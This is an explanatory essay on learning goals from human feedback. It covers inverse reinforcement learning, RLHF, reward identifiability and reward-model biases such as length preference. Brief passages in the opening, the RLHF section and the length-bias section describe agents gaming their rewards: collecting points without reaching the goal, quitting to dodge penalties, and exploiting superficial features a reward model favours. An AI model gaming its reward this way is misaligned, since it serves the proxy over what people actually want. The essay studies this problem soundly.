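# Learning what people want from ambiguous feedback

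## What does it mean to learn a goal from human feedback?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, demonstrations, corrections and written instructions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, needs a reward function, which is a rule that represents the goal by giving a number to each step of behaviour. Reward learning is useful because for many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. Even in games, where success looks easy to define, hand-written rewards have produced agents that collect intermediate points without reaching the goal, or that quit early to avoid a penalty.

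If a system learns its reward from people, nobody has to write the reward, but human signals are ambiguous. A person may choose one route over another for many different reasons, and can express the same reason in many ways. Several lines of research deal with this ambiguity. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and preference learning infers it from comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on a reward learned in this way, and is best known for its use in training language models. These methods share a few definitions and one rule of probability, and the example of a robot in a garden can show how both work.

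### A robot, a path and a lawn

Suppose a robot has to carry tools from a shed to a house. The environment consists of the states the robot can be in (the cells of a grid covering the garden), the actions it can take in each state (moving to a neighbouring cell), and the probabilities of each action's outcomes (a wheel could slip on wet ground, but in this example every move succeeds). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Researchers call an environment together with a reward function a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

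The return of a trajectory is its total reward:

return = r(s0, a0) + gamma × r(s1, a1) + gamma² × r(s2, a2) + …

Here s0 and a0 are the first state and action, and so on. The discount factor gamma, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the garden gamma is 1, so rewards at every step count the same.

The robot can reach the house by the path, which takes 6 steps and avoids the grass, or by the lawn, which takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of grass. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, and each grass cell subtracts a further g, so the return is −6 for the path and −4 − 2g for the lawn. The number g measures, in steps, how much the owner minds a trampled cell of grass.

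Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known g and looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which crosses the lawn if g is below 1 and follows the path if g is above 1. Reward learning instead tries to infer g from feedback. The owner knows how much she minds, but the robot observes only that she prefers the path. That preference is consistent with any g above 1, whether 1.01 or 50.

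The gap would not matter if the robot only ever had to repeat this one trip. But suppose building work lengthens the path route to 9 steps. The lawn is now better for an owner with g = 2 (−8 against −9), while the path is still better for an owner with g = 3 (−9 against −10). The owner's original choice is logically consistent with both values, so the robot can't deduce from it which route she now prefers. There is a separate body of theory on how far even unlimited feedback could close such gaps.

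### Bayes' rule and the teacher model

The usual way to reason from a signal back to a goal is Bayes' rule:

P(reward | signal) = P(signal | reward) × P(reward) / P(signal)

P(reward) is the prior, the weight that each candidate reward function has before the signal arrives. P(signal | reward) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would have produced that signal. The left side is the posterior, the updated weight. Dividing by P(signal), which is the same for every candidate, only makes the weights add up to 1.

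The likelihood cannot come from the garden. It is a claim about the person, the teacher in the vocabulary of the field, and the learner has to assume it. This assumption is the teacher model. The simplest one holds that people always pick the better option, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann choice model, which lets people err and makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

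P(option i) = exp(beta × value of i) / sum over all options j of exp(beta × value of j)

Beta says how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At beta = 0 she chooses at random, and as beta grows she approaches perfection. With only two options, dividing top and bottom by the exponential for A leaves a simpler formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change its predictions. Doubling every reward while halving beta doesn't change them either.

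Suppose the robot considers three values of g, with equal prior weight on each, and beta is 1. For g = 2, the path is worth −6 and the lawn −8. The difference is 2, so the probability that the owner picks the path is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other two values of g.

| g | Path return minus lawn return | Probability of choosing the path | Weight before | Weight after |
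|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Dividing each of the three probabilities by their total, 2.13, gives the last column. After one choice, g = 0.5 has lost most of its weight, while g = 2 and g = 3 have nearly equal weights. If she picks the path again on another day, the weights become about 0.04, 0.43 and 0.53.

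These numbers depend on beta as much as on the choice. With beta at 0.1, which describes a very careless teacher, one choice of the path gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37, hardly different from the prior. With beta at 5, the probability of g = 0.5 falls almost to zero, and g = 2 and g = 3 split the rest evenly, because a near-perfect teacher would take the path in either case. The numbers also depend on the prior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from equal weights, as the robot did, and notes that other priors could include knowledge about the domain or the demonstrator. Finally, the robot can't learn a goal that isn't on its list of candidates. If the owner likes the path because it is in the shade, no value of g describes her.

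When the building work starts, the robot has to choose a path using its three weights. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits Ramachandran and Amir, whose 2007 paper is the standard reference for the Bayesian approach, with showing that acting on the average of the posterior minimises the expected loss. The average g after the first choice is about 2.27. With that value, crossing the lawn scores −8.5 and the 9-step path scores −9. The robot therefore crosses the lawn, which is the better route if g is 2 but not if g is 3.

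Unlike a single choice, a demonstration involves many actions, and each one affects later rewards as well as the immediate one. The Boltzmann model therefore uses each action's Q-value, which is the expected return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The probability of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. An exact calculation would also include the probabilities of the environment's responses, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these are the same for every candidate reward and cancel.

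The computation is harder in practice than in the garden example because real reward functions have many continuous parameters, so nobody can list all the candidates. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the learner also needs the Q-values of the whole environment for each candidate it examines. Ramachandran and Amir used a random walk through the possible reward functions. Their algorithm starts at one reward function, proposes a neighbouring one, always moves if the neighbour is more probable, and sometimes moves if it is less probable. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

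*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites experiments in which the Boltzmann model supported accurate learning from human demonstrations and predicted human actions. This is evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't show that people's errors follow the formula. Researchers also disagree about which quantity the formula should contain. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people often judge behaviour by anticipating its outcome and comparing it with the alternatives, so they replace reward with a measure of how far the behaviour falls short of those alternatives. The two versions agree in the garden example, but they can differ when a person sees only part of a trajectory.

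The Boltzmann model allows for noise, meaning random errors that vary from one judgement to the next and average out over repetitions. For example, the owner might occasionally pick the lawn because she was not paying attention. Bias is an error in the same direction each time, such as always thinking the path is shorter than it is, so repetition does not average it out. How bias affects a learner whose model of the teacher omits it is a large subject of its own.

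### One goal, many signals

A person can also express the same goal through many different signals. An owner with g = 2 could compare the two routes, as above, or walk the path herself while the robot watches. She could also push the robot off the grass once it had started across, press the stop button as it reached the edge, or say "keep off the lawn".

All of these signals come from the same goal, but a learner that took each one literally would draw different conclusions from them. Taken literally, "keep off the lawn" forbids the robot from ever crossing the grass, as though g were infinite, but after the building work this owner would want it to cross. When she presses the stop button, the robot can infer that something was wrong, but not whether it was the grass, the speed or a child on the lawn. Pushing the robot takes her some effort, so a push is also evidence of how much she minds.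 Each kind of signal needs its own likelihood, though one general model can supply many of them.

Feedback on language models is just as varied. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, sorts it into orderings (this answer is better than that one), scores, and language, which includes both direct edits and comments such as a request for a more formal tone. According to the survey, most large training pipelines still rely mainly on choices between two answers because these are easy to collect. The survey also describes the resulting labels as sparse in information and ambiguous, because a labeller may have preferred an answer for its facts, its style or its safety, and the label does not record which.

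### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimise a policy against that model. The outline below follows Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt, and a whole response counts as one action. Before these steps, engineers usually train the language model on written examples of good answers so that it responds to questions at all.

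To provide a comparison, a labeller reads two responses the model wrote to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Few people could write down a formula that scores the second response higher, but almost anyone can pick it. Lambert says a core reason this data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

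The comparisons are then used to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with beta fixed at 1, since the network can scale its own scores. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose the rocket story, and the network scores it 1.5 and the Apollo summary 0.5, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the rocket story's score up and the summary's down.

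In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward-model score − c × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and c sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy fitted to a limited set of human choices, and a policy that strays far from the responses people compared can get high scores that no labeller would endorse. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

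The robot kept a weight for every candidate, but the standard recipe keeps only the reward function that best fits the data and optimises against it as though it were the goal. In the garden, a higher g always makes the choice of the path more probable, so the best fit to a single such choice is the largest g on the list. If there is no list, the best fit is a g without limit. The effect is milder with many comparisons and a well-behaved network, but the uncertainty is still lost before optimisation begins. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the reward function is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to train a policy, and a function that predicts comparisons well may still lead to poor policies.

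### What human comparisons do now

Christiano and colleagues used the method on Atari games in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used roughly 100,000 comparisons, made it standard in 2022. In those years, nearly all of the reward signal came from human judgement. Some now comes from AI-written judgements and automatic checks.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It compares the final result of a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs tests on code. Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it doesn't require fitting a reward model. Kim and colleagues credit this technique with progress on tasks that need long reasoning, but they also note that many realistic language tasks have no reliable checker, so those tasks still need feedback on preferences.

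Language models judge many of the remaining cases. A model either compares two responses, as a human labeller would, or grades one response against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. The grades for these criteria are then combined into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that rubrics extend the method beyond domains where answers can be checked, but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Much of the shift to AI judgements is due to cost. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. He also passes on a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and that model-generated data is the reverse.

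The rule needs some care because Lambert's own book lists biases that human labellers repeatedly show, including preferences for long answers, flattery and a strong opening. The baseline for measuring bias also matters. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI judge's preference probabilities and the human ones. By that definition people are unbiased whatever they choose, so the comparison can show where a model differs from its labellers but not where the labellers are wrong.

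*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that training leading models has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Lambert, speaking in March 2026, gave it less weight, saying that human preferences "haven't gone away" but are no longer the industry's main focus. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can remain in daily use after research attention has moved elsewhere, and Lambert also says that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but such data can come from people or from models. According to Lambert, only the companies that build the latest systems know the exact balance between the two.

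## How much could unlimited feedback reveal about the goal?

After seeing the owner choose the path, the robot in the garden was still unsure how much she minds trampled grass. Watching her for longer would help, but even if the robot could watch forever and its teacher model were exactly right, several reward functions might still fit everything it saw equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Whether it causes trouble depends on how the robot uses the reward function it learns.

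### Goals that produce the same data

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity remains for the most common kinds of feedback. They treat each kind of feedback as a function that takes a reward function and returns all the data that a teacher with that reward would eventually produce. Reward functions that lead to the same data form a group, and a learner that fits the data perfectly could end up with any member of the true goal's group. They also treat the intended use of the learned reward as a function, whose output might be the best policy for some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if the output is the same for every member of a group.

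In the garden example, if the owner never errs, all values of g above 1 belong to one group. The ambiguity is harmless while the robot only has to choose between the two original routes, because the path is best for every g in the group. After the building work, the better route depends on which g in the group is the true one.

The framework also shows that calculation can't restore lost information. For example, two goals with the same Q-values also have the same best policy, because the Q-values determine which actions are best. A learner that sees only the policy therefore can't tell the two goals apart.

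### Potential shaping and redistribution

To describe the groups, Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a step depend on the state, the action and the successor state s', which is the state the action leads to. Two kinds of change to such a reward function matter most.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. It starts from a potential, Phi, which gives a number to each state, and adds a term to the reward of every step:

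new reward = r(s, a, s') + gamma × Phi(s') − Phi(s)

Each step earns the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over three steps, the additions to the return are

(gamma × Phi(s1) − Phi(s0)) + gamma × (gamma × Phi(s2) − Phi(s1)) + gamma² × (gamma × Phi(s3) − Phi(s2))

Phi(s1) and Phi(s2) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, multiplied by the same power of gamma, so they cancel and leave only gamma³ × Phi(s3) − Phi(s0). On a longer trajectory the power of gamma grows, so the last term shrinks towards zero if gamma is below 1. The return of every trajectory from s0 then changes by the same amount, −Phi(s0), so the best trajectory stays the best.

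Suppose gamma is 0.9 and the path has a gate with a potential of 3, while every other cell has a potential of 0. Entering the gate adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 3, which discounting reduces to 2.7, so the two cancel. The owner would therefore make the same choices if she had no feelings about the gate, even though someone reading this reward function might conclude that she loves to see the robot arrive there and hates to see it leave.

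Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that for any addition other than potential shaping, there is some reward function and some environment where none of the original best policies is still optimal.

Redistribution over successor states involves chance. Suppose the robot can take a short cut down a slope. Half the time it reaches the terrace, and half the time it slides into a flower bed. One reward function gives 0 for the flower bed and 2 for the terrace, while another gives 1 for each. Both average 1. The outcome is unknown when the robot chooses the short cut, so only the average can affect the choice. Skalse and colleagues count any change as redistribution if it keeps this average the same for every state and action. The reward of an impossible step can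 be any number, since it has no weight in the average.

### What each kind of feedback determines

The table below gives Skalse and colleagues' results for six kinds of feedback. A fragment is a piece of a trajectory that can start anywhere and be as short as a single step. "Noisy" means that the teacher errs according to the Boltzmann model with a beta that the learner knows.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
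|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
| Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the overall scale and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open; the full extent is unknown | Not always |
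| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |

An optimal policy shows which actions are best, but not by how much. A learner could assign almost any penalty to the other actions and still predict the same behaviour. The table entry also assumes that the teacher shows every best action. If she may show just one of several best actions, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

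A Boltzmann policy reveals more because the teacher sometimes takes inferior actions, and she takes them less often the worse they are. At a beta of 1, if she picks one action 7.4 times as often as another, its Q-value is 2 higher. But a Q-value combines the immediate reward with everything that follows, and the policy doesn't show how much comes from each, so it can't reveal potential shaping, which moves reward between the two.

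The same mechanism explains why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. An owner who never errs picks the path over the lawn every time, and the robot learns only that g is above 1. If she errs as the Boltzmann model predicts, the robot can estimate p, the share of times she picks the path, and solve the formula for the difference in return:

difference in return = (1 / beta) × log(p / (1 − p))

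If p is 0.88 and beta is 1, the difference is about 2. The path's return exceeds the lawn's by 2g − 2, so g is about 2. We can infer how much she minds because she sometimes makes mistakes.

Comparing fragments reveals more than comparing whole trajectories because a fragment can be empty, with a return of zero. The difference in return between a single step and an empty fragment is that step's reward, so repeating the comparison for every possible step recovers the whole reward function. With whole trajectories, the learner can find each return only relative to the others. In practice, few people could meaningfully answer "is this one step better than nothing?", and the proof needs them to answer it many times.

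The proof also depends on the exact form of the noise. An owner might press the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the stakes. She would then pick the path 90 times in 100 whether g is 2 or 50, so a robot couldn't learn from her mistakes how much she minds. If it assumed Boltzmann noise with a beta of 1, it would compute a difference of 2.2 and settle on a g of 2.1 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise lack the property their result relies on.

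Even noiseless comparisons may not identify the best policy. Suppose the owner ranks three outcomes, with the terrace first, then the path, then the flower bed. The robot must choose between the path and the slope. The slope leads to the terrace or the flower bed with equal probability. If the terrace is worth 10, the path 4 and the flower bed 0, the slope is better because it averages 5. If the path is worth 6 instead, the path is better. Both sets of values produce the same ranking, so the robot can't tell which is right, however many times the owner repeats it. It could tell which option is better if she compared the path with the gamble itself. If no chance were involved, the ranking would be enough, because the robot could aim for the trajectory she ranks highest.

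### When the environment changes

Each "yes" in the table assumes that the robot acts in the environment it learned about. Suppose the owner's true rewards on the slope are 0 for the flower bed and 2 for the terrace, but the robot has learned 1 for each from her demonstrations. In dry weather, the robot is equally likely to end up in either place, so the true and learned rewards both average 1. After rain, it slides into the flower bed with probability 0.9 and reaches the terrace with probability 0.1. The true average falls to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while the learned average is still 1.

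If another route is worth 0.5, both reward functions favour the slope in dry weather, so watching the owner only then will never expose the error. In the rain, she would take the other route, but the robot would still go down the slope.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how general this failure is. It covers any true reward function and any two environments that have the same states and actions but different outcome probabilities. For each state and action where the probabilities differ, any number can be chosen as the average reward in the new environment. Some reward function will produce all of these averages while differing from the true one only by redistribution in the training environment.

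The proof takes one pair of equations for each such state and action. Suppose we want the slope to average −10 in the rain. If x is the reward for the flower bed and y the reward for the terrace, then

0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.9x + 0.1y = −10

The solution is x = −12.75 and y = 14.75. The equations have a solution whenever the two sets of probabilities differ, so the same method works for any target. Optimal and Boltzmann policies both depend on the reward only through Q-values, which redistribution leaves unchanged. So knowing either policy guarantees nothing about the reward of these actions in the new environment.

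However, the theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards. If rain changed the probabilities only to 0.51 and 0.49, x would have to be −549 and y 551 to produce the same average of −10. A learner that keeps its rewards within a modest range would never choose such values. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that learned rewards usually fail this badly after a small change.

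It also requires rewards that depend on the successor state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, going down the slope has a single reward, and there is nothing to redistribute. Many researchers make this assumption, and it limits them little when they are designing a task, because they can express the same goal by adding states to the model. But a learner may have no data about those extra states, so for the learner the restriction is a real assumption about the owner, that the reward for going down the slope is the same wherever the robot ends up.

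The theorem doesn't apply to noisy comparisons, because a person who compares two finished trips can see where each one ended. The owner would usually rank a trip that ended on the terrace above one that ended in the flower bed, and over many comparisons this would rule out equal rewards for the two. The only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy in any environment with the same discount factor. Comparisons still give no information about steps that were unreachable in training, so the learned reward may be wrong about them in a new environment that makes them possible.

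### Learning from several environments

A learner can tell two goals apart when a change of environment exposes the difference between them. Combining kinds of feedback can also help, but Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds share similar ambiguities in a fixed environment.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that a better experiment would remove. Adding a constant to all rewards, or changing their units, doesn't affect the agent's behavior in any environment, and Amin and Singh regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial. They illustrate the other kind with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and visit it whenever it lies on a shortest route to x. Moving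 the walls shows that y does have value. In a further maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which reveals something about their relative worth.

Amin and Singh then ask how many experiments a learner would need if it could build any environment it liked. Their method has two stages:

- The learner pairs up states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state. The choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Repeating this like a knockout tournament finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. For 100 states, each takes about seven rounds.
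- The learner gives the worst state a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. In every other state, it offers a choice between staying and a gamble between the worst and best states. If the agent stays when the gamble is worth 0.5, the state is worth at least 0.5, and the next gamble can be worth 0.75. Each experiment halves the uncertainty about every state at once, so ten experiments locate each reward to within about a thousandth.

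A learner that can observe the agent in any environment it chooses can recover the reward function, except for its scale and an added constant. This requires that the agent acts optimally, the learner sees its full policy, and rewards depend only on the state. Amin and Singh consider such control over the environment unrealistic. For a learner with a limited set of environments, they propose choosing at each stage the one that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of reward functions that remain possible.

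Two environments can be enough if the agent's errors are also informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that earn a bonus for varying their actions, and so behave much like Boltzmann teachers. For one such agent, they show that every compatible reward function has the form

r(s, a) = lambda × log P(a | s) + v(s) − gamma × (average of v over successor states)

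Here P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, lambda is the weight of the bonus, and v can assign any number to each state. Each choice of v produces a different reward function but the same policy.

Counting unknowns shows why v is free. A grid of 100 cells with 4 actions has 400 rewards. The policy gives only 3 independent probabilities per cell, since the four must add up to 1, or 300 in all. The 100 missing numbers are the values of v, one per cell. If the learner also observes an agent with the same reward function in another environment, it gets a second formula for the rewards, with its own v. Setting the two formulas equal gives 400 equations with 200 unknowns. If the environments differ in the right way, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

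*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "differ in the right way" into a condition that a computer can check. The equations must place 199 independent constraints on the 200 unknowns, which leaves only the constant undetermined. The researchers tested the condition on a simulated grid of this size. A random step to a neighbouring cell replaced a move with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

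They had the same success when only the discount factor differed. The gate example shows why this can work. Its potential of 3 was harmless at a gamma of 0.9 because the 2.7 on entry cancelled the discounted penalty for leaving. For a less patient agent with a gamma of 0.5, the same rewards are worth 2.7 on entry and, after discounting, −1.5 on exit. The net gain of 1.2 makes the gate attractive, so this agent's behaviour can show whether the reward was real.

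These results require the restriction discussed above, that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Cao and colleagues make this assumption. If the reward could also depend on the successor state, adding more environments with the same discount factor would never remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, since shaping doesn't change the best policy in any of them. But the remaining ambiguity would be harmless for planning with that discount factor.

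Some ambiguity remains even under the narrower assumption. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. The owner's choices can't reveal that she loves rain, for example, because she can't make it rain. The robot doesn't need this information to act well, since it can't make it rain either. In a simulated windy grid, four experts facing different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous and a fifth expert added no information.

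The learner also has to know how patient each agent is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines experts with unknown discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward function that explained the behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. In the study's other test problems, only the true discount factors fitted. If the learner must also infer what mistakes people make, it faces another kind of ambiguity.

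### Measuring the distance between goals

Comparing rewards number by number is not a reliable way to tell how close a learned reward function is to the true one. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers but no decisions, while two functions with tiny rewards can be almost equal numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

Training a policy on the learned reward and watching how it behaves can mislead as well. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. In training, the agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

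Gleave and colleagues therefore developed a distance that ignores harmless differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + average of [gamma × r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − gamma × r(S, A, S')]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Any potential added at s or s' appears once in the original reward and once, with the opposite sign, in the average, so it cancels. The last term removes constants. The distance is then

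distance = square root of ((1 − correlation) / 2)

where the correlation is between the two standard forms over a chosen range of steps. Correlation ignores units, so scaling has no effect. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this a pseudometric, meaning a distance that can be zero between functions that are not identical.

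A small EPIC distance also limits regret, which is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − gamma)

K is smaller when the chosen range of steps better covers what the two best policies do. If the range covers all conceivable steps equally, K can reach the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the grid of 100 cells that is 40,000, and at a gamma of 0.9 the distance is then multiplied by 6.4 million, so the guarantee is informative only for distances of no more than a few millionths. A range closer to the policies' behaviour gives a stronger guarantee. In the team's experiments, EPIC predicted how well trained policies performed.

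*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a practical problem with EPIC's standard form, which averages over random pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. A learned reward model may score such steps inaccurately because they do not appear in its training data. The paper proposes an alternative distance, DARD, that uses the environment's transition probabilities instead.

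*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also uses those probabilities. It starts from a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. STARC removes shaping and redistribution from each function, divides what remains by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is small, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies would produce large regret. EPIC offers neither guarantee under the paper's definition of regret, which covers all pairs of policies and not only the best ones.

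No distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment. If the next state were random whatever the robot did, all policies would score the same and regret would always be zero. STARC avoids this problem because it measures distance relative to one environment, but that makes it unsuitable for predicting behaviour elsewhere. On the dry slope, STARC gives a distance of zero between the rewards (0, 2) and (1, 1), although they lead to different choices in the rain. EPIC separates them, but it also counts differences that don't matter in dry weather.

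Both distances need a true reward function to compare against, and there rarely is one outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned reward functions with each other, because a result is more likely to be right if several methods reach it. That is reasonable for random errors, but methods that learn from the same kind of feedback in the same environment also share its ambiguities, so their agreement can't show which of the reward functions that fit the feedback is the true goal.

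## With limited data, which of the compatible goals does a learner settle on?

With unlimited noisy comparisons, the robot in the garden could work out exactly how much the owner minds trampled grass, but with ten it can't. Suppose beta is 1 and she picks the path 9 times out of 10. A share of 0.9 gives a g of 2.1, but the 95% confidence interval for her true share runs from 0.55 to 0.997, which puts g anywhere between about 1.1 and 4. After the building work, the lawn is better if g is below 2.5 and the path is better if g is above it, so ten comparisons aren't enough to choose between them. If she picked the path 900 times out of 1,000, the interval for g would shrink to between 2.0 and 2.2, and the lawn would be the clear choice.

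The robot had to learn only one number, and the number's link to grass was given in advance. A reward model for language has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody specifies which properties of an answer matter. Even after 100,000 comparisons, a huge variety of reward functions fit the data about equally well but give different scores to answers unlike those in the data. Which one the learner ends up with depends on accidental correlations in the data, the network's starting point and the training method. Training usually makes one or two passes through the comparisons and adjusts the network a little at each step, so it produces a function that fits well and can be reached from the starting point in relatively few small steps.

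### Longer or better?

Suppose a labeller compares 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 950 of them the better answer is also the longer one. She picks the better answer 92% of the time, whatever its length. A reward function that measured quality perfectly would predict 920 of her choices, and one that only counted words would predict 878. The two functions rank the answers differently in 50 pairs, so only those pairs can show whether she prefers better answers or longer ones.

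The 50 pairs would be enough to favour a perfect measure of quality over length, but the network has to build its own measure from the text, and that measure will be imperfect. Length is easy to compute, and when the network can't tell which answer is better, guessing the longer one is right 95% of the time. Giving length some weight therefore improves its predictions, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove that weight. The training method may add to the problem. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that networks trained in the usual way learn simple functions that explain the data before complicated ones.

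*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion and compares it to a video game in which the coin always lies on the right. An agent can learn to run right when the goal was to get the coin.

Length is the best-known case in language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that labellers choose longer answers disproportionately often. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text as other features that can raise a score. Recent reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation between score and length on a standard benchmark was 0.37 for one open reward model and 0.27 for another. Some longer answers are better, so the correlation alone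 doesn't prove a bias.

Removing the influence of length is difficult. *One Bias After Another* tried a correction based on a probe, a simple predictor that reads a property from a network's internal activity. On data unlike the data used to build the probe, the first model's correlation rose to 0.44 and the second model's did not change significantly. Other methods balance the lengths in the training data or give length a separate score and discard it. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that both methods lower the correlation but also lower overall accuracy and more than double the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. If several superficial features go together with quality, correcting for one also leaves the others for a policy to exploit, which is the substitution that the paper's title refers to.

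### The network's starting point

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on the comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much chance alone affects the outcome in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model from Google, that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and network size.

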